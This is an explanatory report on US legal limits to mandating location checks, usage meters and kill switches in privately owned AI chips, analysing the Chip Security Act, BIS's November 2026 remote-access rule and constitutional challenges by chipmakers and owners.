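# Legal limits on requiring monitoring mechanisms inside privately owned AI chips

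## What the chips would report, and which laws limit such a requirement

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Data centers hold thousands of the most advanced ones. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions, so US lawmakers and researchers have proposed putting a mechanism on each chip that would show its location. Other proposals would have the chip keep a record of its work, or stop working unless someone renews its permission to run. All of these mechanisms would operate on privately owned hardware. US law has no single rule for this, so the limits come from rules on agency powers, searches, property and speech, most of which are decades older than AI chips.

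### Owners, resellers and smugglers

Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, sells some of them directly to the companies that will use them. Others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors to scattered small resellers. Ownership passes with each sale, as with any other equipment, and the original seller's responsibility mostly ends there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a later diversion (movement of the chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow) only if it knew that the reseller intended one. However, a seller must ask questions when there are warning signs, and may not deliberately remain ignorant. A foreign reseller who diverts chips also breaks US law, but proving it may require company records and site visits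 in another country.

That job falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither officials nor exporters have a reliable way to know who holds a chip after it is exported. In one case in the paper, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Inspectors may also be shown fakes. Avellar and Grunewald report that prosecutors who indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro in 2026 alleged that the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm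 assistant during the inspection.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise cautions that such models are based on just over ten known smuggling schemes, and that nobody knows what share of the trade those represent. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This requires agents to get physical access to each shipment they track.

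Besides detecting smuggling, a government might require monitoring to verify how much computation went into training a model. Some rules for AI developers depend on that amount. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to check the developer's figure, and a treaty limiting AI development would leave states with the same problem. For this purpose, a government would want chips to report how much computation they perform more than where they are. It would also want to monitor chips within its own borders, where owners have the strongest legal rights.

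### Location verification

Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is in the place its export authorization specifies. An inspector can do this with a list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a recall, in which BIS would pick a chip at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that satellite positioning, the obvious electronic method, works poorly because signals often fail to get through data-center walls and researchers have faked them for about $200. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared five families of methods for accuracy, security, repeatability and whether an outsider could verify the result. Tavenner reports that only physical inspection and timing a signal to the chip and back passed.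 In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

Delay-based location verification, the timing method, starts from a secret cryptographic key that is unique to each chip. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with the key, so that the server can tell which chip answered, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance d, in kilometers, is

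d = 200 × t/2 = 100t

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. This is only a maximum distance, since the chip could be next door on a slow connection, but a maximum is often enough for export control. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a reply that gets back to a server in Seoul in under 6 milliseconds cannot have come from Qingdao over fiber. With several servers, each measurement gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

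On real networks the distance bound is less precise, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS describes a packet that went from Moscow to New York via Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. Congestion and routing deals between network operators add further delay. In the same report, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula converts 356 milliseconds to 35,600 km, which doesn't exclude any location, since no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The servers therefore have to be near the chips and well connected to them for the bound to be useful.

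The method works with decent connections. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a cloud machine in which round-trip times ruled out 9 of 11 false data-center locations but not the true one. Published accuracy figures vary with their assumptions. IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, and CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for chip location checks, says about 50 miles. The best current estimate is probably CSET's, at about 20 miles (32 km) under the best conditions; Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays it from another outlet, Tech Times. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers, or always to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru just across the water. It also doesn't show who is using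 the chip.

A smuggler could slow the chip's replies, but that only widens the circle where the chip could be, and a regulator can refuse to clear any chip that takes too long. Speeding up the replies is more dangerous. If the regulator has allowed for ordinary internet delays, a private fiber line can make a distant chip look close. The regulator could instead calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no equipment can exceed, but then the same 10-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 1,500 km. Rough trials by IAPS suggested that this stricter test might fail to clear nearby chips more than half the time. An attacker could also copy the chip's key or take over some of the landmark servers. And the method can't locate a chip while it is in a crate or a warehouse, because an unpowered chip can't reply.

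The idea is still attractive because it needs little new equipment. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work (firmware is the low-level software that runs a device) would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia already has its own tool and will require non-US cloud operators to run it, Udinmwen reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). Delay-based verification also reveals little about the owner. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that it would reveal nothing about what the customer does with the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more elaborate design that could reveal even less, because the chip works out its own position and sends only a verifiable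 statement that it is in a permitted area.

### Usage metering

A usage meter records how much computation a chip performs, or what kind. Much of what a meter needs already exists. Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power draw and traffic to neighboring chips. But engineers added these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because firmware can access them. An owner with a reason to cheat could presumably do so through the firmware.

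Tougher designs exist only as proposals. One would put a separate supervising processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. Another would spread some 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance of authorized computation. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such a meter, and that it would take 4 more years before enough chips carried it.

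Metering is more intrusive than a location check because it reveals information about the owner's business. A record of operations over time could show when a company began a large training run and how big it was, which competitors would like to know. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favors reports that prove a limited claim, such as the total computation used, without exposing code or data. It also warns that careless designs could give governments a new surveillance tool.

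### Remote disablement

Remote disablement stops or slows a chip from a distance. The direct method is to send the chip a command. A second method, which researchers call offline licensing, requires no contact at the moment of shutdown. The chip runs only with a valid license code, uses up the license as it computes, and throttles or turns off when the license runs out. This method requires a trustworthy meter inside the chip. A third method depends on location, and a chip loses some or all of its functions if it cannot prove that it is in a permitted country.

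Commercial products already use similar controls. Owners can disable a stolen iPhone remotely, printer companies lock cartridges to a region, and CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell operating licenses that let them deactivate certain features. In those cases, the customer asked for the feature or agreed to it in a contract. A government mandate would remove that choice, and errors would have much larger consequences. A mistaken shutdown would idle a data center, which is more serious than the inquiry that would follow a wrong location reading.

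### Four legal questions

No court appears to have ruled on a requirement to monitor AI chips. Courts have had little to rule on, since the leading US proposal, the Chip Security Act, was still a bill in early December 2026. Legal scholars have also written little on the subject. In a law-journal note on the bill, Shao (2026) organizes the legal discussion around three federal statutes rather than the Constitution. The arguments below therefore rest on general doctrine.

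An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. BIS draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to Shao, ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and to run a licensing procedure for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A license condition is a duty that someone accepts in return for permission to export or keep a controlled item. A condition requiring someone to show an exported chip's location fits that scheme well enough. An order to meter every chip in Texas would be much harder to fit, because those chips stay in the United States. Congress could grant the missing authority by statute, but the requirement would still have to be constitutional.

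The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, or when it physically trespasses on someone's property to get information. It seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with the owner's possession. A location check or a meter might be a search, and a remote shutdown looks more like a seizure. Either is lawful if it is reasonable. Courts may allow an administrative search, which is an inspection to enforce regulations, without a criminal warrant if other safeguards exist. The government could also invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, though courts have narrowed this rule. Routing the data through Nvidia would not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment, because a company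 that collects information under legal compulsion can count as the government's agent.

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. A taking can be an outright appropriation, a physical occupation or a regulation severe enough to amount to one. Courts judge whether a regulation is that severe mostly by the owner's economic loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. Someone who bought a chip knowing that it contained a locator can hardly claim that the locator upset their expectations. Owners have a better argument if the mechanism is retrofitted to a chip they already own, and a stronger one still if a command permanently disables a working chip. The usual remedy is money, so a takings claim is more likely to make a mandate expensive than to stop it.

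The First Amendment generally prevents the government from forcing people to speak, as well as from silencing them. Businesses get less protection when the required statement is purely factual, which is why companies file so many reports without challenging them on constitutional grounds. A chip owner might still object to continuously reporting its computing to the government. The manufacturer could object that the law forces its engineers to write code against their wishes and to sign it with the company's cryptographic key. Several federal courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but they have protected it less when a law targets what the code does.

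### Three affected parties

The chipmaker has to do most of the work, including designing the mechanism, writing the firmware and perhaps running the servers, so it is the natural party to argue that BIS has exceeded its authority or that the mandate compels speech. It is badly placed to challenge a search or taking of chips it has sold, because it no longer owns them. It is better placed to object if the search or taking involves data in its own files.

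A US owner, such as a cloud company, can raise all the constitutional claims in its own name. Corporations have Fourth Amendment rights and can demand compensation for a taking. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips before they go to a foreign country or change hands in one, so it would cover an American company's chips in Malaysia but not those in a domestic data center. The Constitution still largely protects that company abroad, although courts have been less likely to require warrants there.

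Foreign owners of exported chips would be subject to most of the monitoring and have the weakest rights against it. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover US agents' search of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), it held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreign owners have a slightly better chance under takings law. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court required a foreign owner to show substantial connections to the United States before claiming compensation for property overseas, which some chip buyers might be able to do. Most would do better to seek help from their own governments, which can investigate the seller or ban the mechanism on their territory.

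## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a check on advanced AI chips sent abroad, so officials could find out whether anyone had diverted them to China or another restricted country. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since 2025, mostly in the chip industry's favor. The first version would have required location verification for every covered chip, while the latest would let some exporters comply by sending someone to count the chips.

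### Progress through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated May 8. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips when he worked as a physicist. Three more members of each party joined as original cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

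The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published that afternoon, reports a voice vote, which produces no tally. Other accounts report a 42–0 vote. Both could be right, since a member can ask for a recorded vote after a voice vote.

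The sponsors' best chance of passing the bill is to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga drafted an amendment to do this in August 2025, but it did not become law that year. On June 28, 2026, he submitted another to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may offer on the floor. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three China-related export measures to the NDAA. The House passed its version of the NDAA on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*.

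Senate approval took longer. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly backed the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval needed. On December 4 the final text was still unpublished, though negotiators expected to release it within days. Both chambers and the president would then have to approve the package. Until the text appears, Huizenga's June amendment is probably the best guide to what might pass.

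### What the bill would require

The original House bill is the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses of the version the committee approved in March 2026. The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), repeats much of the committee's wording, with some important changes.

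The Commerce Department sorts controlled goods by classification number. The May 2025 text covered the numbers for high-performance AI chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090), along with some related entries. It would have applied to a few very powerful gaming cards. The June amendment keeps both numbers and adds "functionally equivalent" products, but it limits the duty to products designed or marketed for data centers. It also excludes central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic.

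The biggest change is that a covered chip no longer has to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export, as the May 2025 text required. The committee's version instead requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This could be an on-site audit or inventory, or delay-based location verification, which the bill calls "ping-based". The June amendment also accepts any other method that Commerce finds convincing, and, if a US-headquartered company keeps continuous control of the chips, its periodic statements that they are all accounted for. The text does not go as far as Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill and said, in remarks that Faisal quotes, that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A US cloud company that runs its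 own data center in Malaysia could probably comply without changing its chips.

The mechanism also has less to verify. The June amendment defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. A check would therefore have to show that the chip was not in China, which delay-based verification can often do, but not that it was in the right building. It also would not have to detect a Chinese company using a chip that had stayed in Malaysia.

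Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. This is a weakness because smugglers have already used real chips and replicas to fool inspectors. Commerce could fix it by regulation, since it decides which mechanisms are acceptable.

The deadlines have also become looser:

| Duty | May 2025 text | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
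|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within 1 year | Optional |
| First study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Required within 2 years of the study | Optional, within 2 years of the study | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

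If the June wording became law at the end of 2026, the first mechanisms would be due at the end of 2027, and further ones might not arrive until about the end of 2030. The amendment also makes the main duty depend on a report that Commerce must send Congress within 210 days. The committee's text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June wording requires it to the extent consistent with the report's recommendations. If Commerce recommended only audits, the law might require only audits.

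The reporting requirement has also changed. Under the May 2025 text, a license holder had to tell BIS only if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the committee's version, the duty arises whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. With delay-based verification, that could include any chip in storage or on a slow connection, so many reports might be about chips that had never moved. Perhaps for this reason, the June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

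Both the May 2025 text and the June amendment let Commerce verify an exported chip's owner and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Rehman would require Commerce to keep this record, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Under the May text, only license holders had to supply information for the record. The June amendment extends that duty to anyone involved in an exported chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight or distribution, so Commerce could demand information from a data center's security contractor. ECRA's confidentiality rule would apply, but it mainly restricts publication.

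### Metering, kill switches and geofencing

The May 2025 text also directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which would be a form of usage metering, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could include remote disablement. Neither topic is in the earlier NDAA amendment, which Huizenga drafted in August 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The June amendment calls for a study of protection against tampering and of any other method that Commerce considers appropriate, which might include metering.

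The August draft also introduced a clause on kill switches and geofencing, which makes a chip work only inside a permitted area. Under the June amendment's version, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than a ban. Commerce would not have to require kill switches, but the clause leaves open whether it could choose to do so later, when it may add further mechanisms.

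If the bill became law as written, a chipmaker would have a good argument that Commerce could not require kill switches under it. Congress would have removed the instruction to study kill switches and mentioned them only to disclaim them. But the clause says that nothing in the section "directs" a kill switch, and a court that reads statutes literally might give weight to the choice of that word over "authorizes". Replacing "directs" with "authorizes" in the final text could settle the question.

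Under the same list, Commerce need not require physical changes to hardware for location verification or apply the section to chips in the United States. The second point matters less because the main duty already covers only exports and transfers abroad.

### The industry's objections

Chipmakers object mainly on security grounds. A chip that answers messages from an outside server has one more feature for hackers to attack, and Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would be a gift to hostile actors. The central record might also be an attractive target, because it would show where the world's most advanced chips are and who uses them. Foreign customers, including those in China, might also distrust American chips and buy elsewhere.

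Shao's law-journal note details the security objection further and ties it to the vagueness of the May 2025 text, which required techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Shao accepts that such broad language can accommodate new technology, but if the bill passed before better methods were on the market, companies would have to use existing ones, whose weaknesses are well documented. The bill defined a security mechanism so broadly that almost anything could qualify, and required Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" only when adding later mechanisms. Shao also complains that the bill lacked means of enforcement, and cites Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, who said that it sought "an easy solution to a complex problem".

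Some of this criticism no longer applies. The June amendment lists acceptable mechanisms and treats any violation as a violation of ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison for willful offenses. It also requires Commerce to consult security experts and to publish a proposed rule within 270 days. But it keeps the "feasible and appropriate" wording and Commerce's wide discretion, and it slightly weakens the cybersecurity protection. The August 2025 draft did not require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine".

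According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, though the industry opposed them. This is an account of a private conversation, but Nvidia's own location tool makes it easy to believe. The option of on-site audits further weakens the objection that the requirements aren't feasible, because a company can count its chips without new technology. Cost is the harder question, especially for small resellers with customers in many countries.

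The sponsors also offer exporters something in return. In the May 2025 text, they predicted that better security would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend looser export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. Commerce could also waive the requirements, but this will rarely help an exporter because the department would first have to find that the requirements unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with foreign competitors.

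### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. A company that a rule directly regulates can usually show this easily. Under the Chip Security Act, that company would be the exporter, often Nvidia or a server builder. Export law regulates transactions, and the exporter needs US permission for its next sale. A buyer in Malaysia may have no US assets from which to collect a fine, but the exporter can require audits as a term of sale. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the duty to companies that only manufacture chips to other firms' designs, so the duty would probably not fall on Taiwan's TSMC.

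An exporter would have difficulty arguing that Congress never authorized a rule requiring a mechanism under the Chip Security Act, because the statute says the Secretary "shall require" one. Two Supreme Court decisions would make that argument stronger if Commerce acted under its existing powers instead. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authorization for rules of great economic and political significance, and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Under the Act, an exporter could still dispute the scope of Commerce's power, such as whether it had read "substantially similar" too broadly in covering an ordinary chip, or whether usage metering counts as an enhancement of a mechanism for detecting diversion.

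Even those arguments would be hard to bring in court. Companies usually challenge regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges strike down rules that are arbitrary or poorly explained. ECRA exempts export controls from most of that act, and the June amendment extends the exemption to chip security. A company could still claim that Commerce had plainly exceeded its statutory power, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. Constitutional claims would survive because the exemption does not mention the Constitution, and under *Webster v. Doe* (1988) Congress must speak very clearly before courts will read a statute as barring them.

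An exporter bringing a constitutional challenge would do better to wait for a particular requirement than to attack the whole act. A facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole, generally fails if the law has some valid applications, and the government could point to a simple inventory at a foreign data center. An as-applied challenge to a specific firmware requirement would still have to overcome a long line of cases holding that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A First Amendment objection to reporting a failed check would probably fail, since the report would be a factual statement about a regulated product.

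Buyers might have standing too. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for cars, because rules that pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles would predictably reduce fuel sales. A cloud company that had to pay for audits or admit inspectors could make a similar argument. Fear of surveillance would not be enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who expected the government to intercept their calls with foreign contacts lost because they could not show that interception was certainly impending. A buyer whose chips had to respond to a weekly location check would have better evidence, but one who only worried about how Commerce might use its records could lose for the same reason.

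The duty affects buyers of used chips because it applies when a chip changes hands within a foreign country. A Malaysian company that already owned chips might need to arrange a retrofit or an audit before selling them to another company in Malaysia. It would have no such duty if it kept the chips where they were.

### Why foreign owners have little protection

The Malaysian company might have standing, because the cost of an audit is a real injury, but it would have difficulty finding a constitutional right to assert.

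In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US agents working with Mexican police had searched a Mexican drug suspect's homes in Mexico without a US warrant while he was in custody in the United States. The Supreme Court read "the people" protected by the Fourth Amendment as those who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection to it, and held that being brought to the United States as a prisoner did not give him that connection. A foreign chip owner with offices and staff in California could argue that its connection was much stronger, but a company whose only link was buying American hardware probably could not. Justice Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote, relied more on the practical difficulty of applying US warrant rules abroad, which would be a less persuasive reason if the check were run from a server in Virginia.

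*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the First Amendment case, matters even to American companies. Congress had required groups that took US money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that this requirement violated the free speech rights of American groups. In the 2020 case, the Court refused to extend that ruling to their foreign affiliates, because the affiliates were separate legal entities without those rights.

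A similar separation could decide a chip case. A US cloud company that directly owns the chips in its Malaysian data center can assert its own constitutional rights. But if a Malaysian subsidiary owns them, as may well happen for tax or regulatory reasons, the subsidiary would have the same problem as any other foreign owner. The parent could still sue over demands made on it in the United States, but it could not claim that a search of the subsidiary's property was a search of its own.

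### If the duty reached chips kept in the United States

Congress could probably require location checks on chips sold and used in the United States, because it already regulates the design of many products in interstate commerce. But the government would lose most of the advantages it has in export cases. It could not argue that the company had no right to make the sale, and courts would have less reason to defer to it on foreign policy grounds. Almost every owner could claim full constitutional protection, and the export exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not cover a domestic program unless Congress extended it.

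*United States v. Karo* (1984) suggests how courts might treat a Fourth Amendment claim. Drug agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether and had an informant sell it to the suspects. The Supreme Court held that transferring the can was not a search, because the transfer alone revealed nothing. Tracking the beeper inside a private home without a warrant was a search, because the agents learned something they could not have learned from outside. By analogy, selling a chip with a locator in it might raise no problem until someone used the locator. A data center has less privacy than a home, and its address is rarely secret, so a location check alone might still be reasonable. A meter that recorded what the owner did with the chips would be harder to defend. Courts also apply special rules to inspections of closely regulated businesses, and the government would surely argue that large data centers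 had become one.

A law limited to exports could also affect American owners. A chipmaker often does not know where a chip will end up, and might find it cheaper to put the same firmware on all of them. Chips in American data centers would then contain locators that the law did not require, and the owners would struggle to show an injury until somebody switched the locators on.

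## The November 2026 remote-access rule and the reach of export law

While Congress was still working on the Chip Security Act, BIS used its existing powers to control what data centers abroad do with American AI chips. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19 and requires a license for chips that go to data centers serving Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule can bind an owner who bought the chips before it existed. Commerce has therefore already claimed authority over privately owned chips long after their sale, although only abroad and mostly through paperwork.

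### Which data centers need a license

Before November 2026, a Chinese company needed a US license to buy advanced chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could often rent the same chips from a Malaysian operator without one. BIS guidance had helped create this gap. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in BIS's authority.

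BIS worked around the gap by regulating the hardware. Under the new rule, anyone who exports an advanced chip, reexports it (sends it from one foreign country to another) or transfers it within a foreign country needs a license if they know that it will go into a data center, in any country, that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The main purpose of the rule is to stop Chinese companies from using data centers elsewhere, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those run by online shops and social media companies.

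According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client alert, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or across several that operate as a unit. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is

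12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

The largest AI data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips, so an operator could cross the threshold by renting out a tiny part of one such data center.

The most important provision for chip owners covers changes in use. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully bought 5,000 chips in 2025 and has served only Malaysian customers. It would now need a license to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS can treat the rental as an in-country transfer, even though the chips are not moved or sold, because export law defines that term to include a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country.

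Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is an odd penalty for an illegal act and suggests that BIS is less sure of its power when nobody is exporting or transferring anything, though it can still threaten the operator's supply of new chips. But Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier deployments, so BIS may be claiming more power than the penalty implies. Its position has hardened since May. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide* (2026) reports that BIS guidance then did not require legitimate data centers to stop using their chips "until further notice".

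The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the seller files certain reports. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide but which it never enforced.

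### What owners and sellers have to find out

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers and on anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. Not asking does not protect them, because export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS may infer knowledge from a deliberate disregard of the facts. A data center that rents chips to a new company in Singapore therefore has to find out whether that company has a Chinese parent.

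None of the main changes BIS lists at the start of the rule requires location verification. Location verification would help enforce the license requirement for the five countries, but it would do little for the remote-access requirement, since a Malaysian data center can serve a Chinese customer without moving any chips. To check compliance with the remote-access requirement by technical means, Commerce would need usage metering or the operator's customer records. It would probably need both, because a meter could show that someone had run a large training job but not who owned the company behind it.

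Commerce has already obtained quite intrusive information by making it a condition of a license. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offered case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, though it may test a sample of each batch. If Commerce can require a laboratory test and customer screening before it will consider a license, it could probably require a location check on the same basis.

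Usage metering would meet more resistance. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify the data from such a mechanism, how they would keep it secure, and whether giving it to the government would violate privacy or proprietary interests. They compare metering to the mechanism in iPhones that blocks unauthorized apps, and ask whether the FBI should be able to log that mechanism's data in a national database. They would limit on-chip firmware to a few critical pieces of information, such as whether a training run has passed a computing threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Reporting the threshold is a modest demand, but the snapshots would contain what is often an AI company's most valuable secret. Bernabei and colleagues still expected leading American AI companies to cooperate,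 since many had already made voluntary safety commitments, but those commitments are weak evidence of how the foreign data centers that BIS now regulates would respond.

### What ECRA lets Commerce require

ECRA lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether an American or a foreigner carries them out. To enforce these controls, Commerce can require licenses and attach conditions to them, demand information, and require compliance measures and the identification of controlled items. It can also monitor shipments, inspect or seize controlled goods, and take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid.

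A license condition is the strongest basis for a monitoring duty. ECRA expressly allows conditions on both American and foreign parties, and an exporter that dislikes a condition can decline the license. But Commerce can attach a condition only where it requires a license. It now requires one for most sales to Malaysia, but not for most sales to Britain or Japan. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses worldwide, but BIS has just repealed it. Commerce could restore a similar requirement or, as the November rule allows, add countries one at a time. It could also make location verification a condition of a license exemption. The exemption for US companies in the five countries already depends on reports from the seller, and Commerce could require those reports to include proof of each chip's location.

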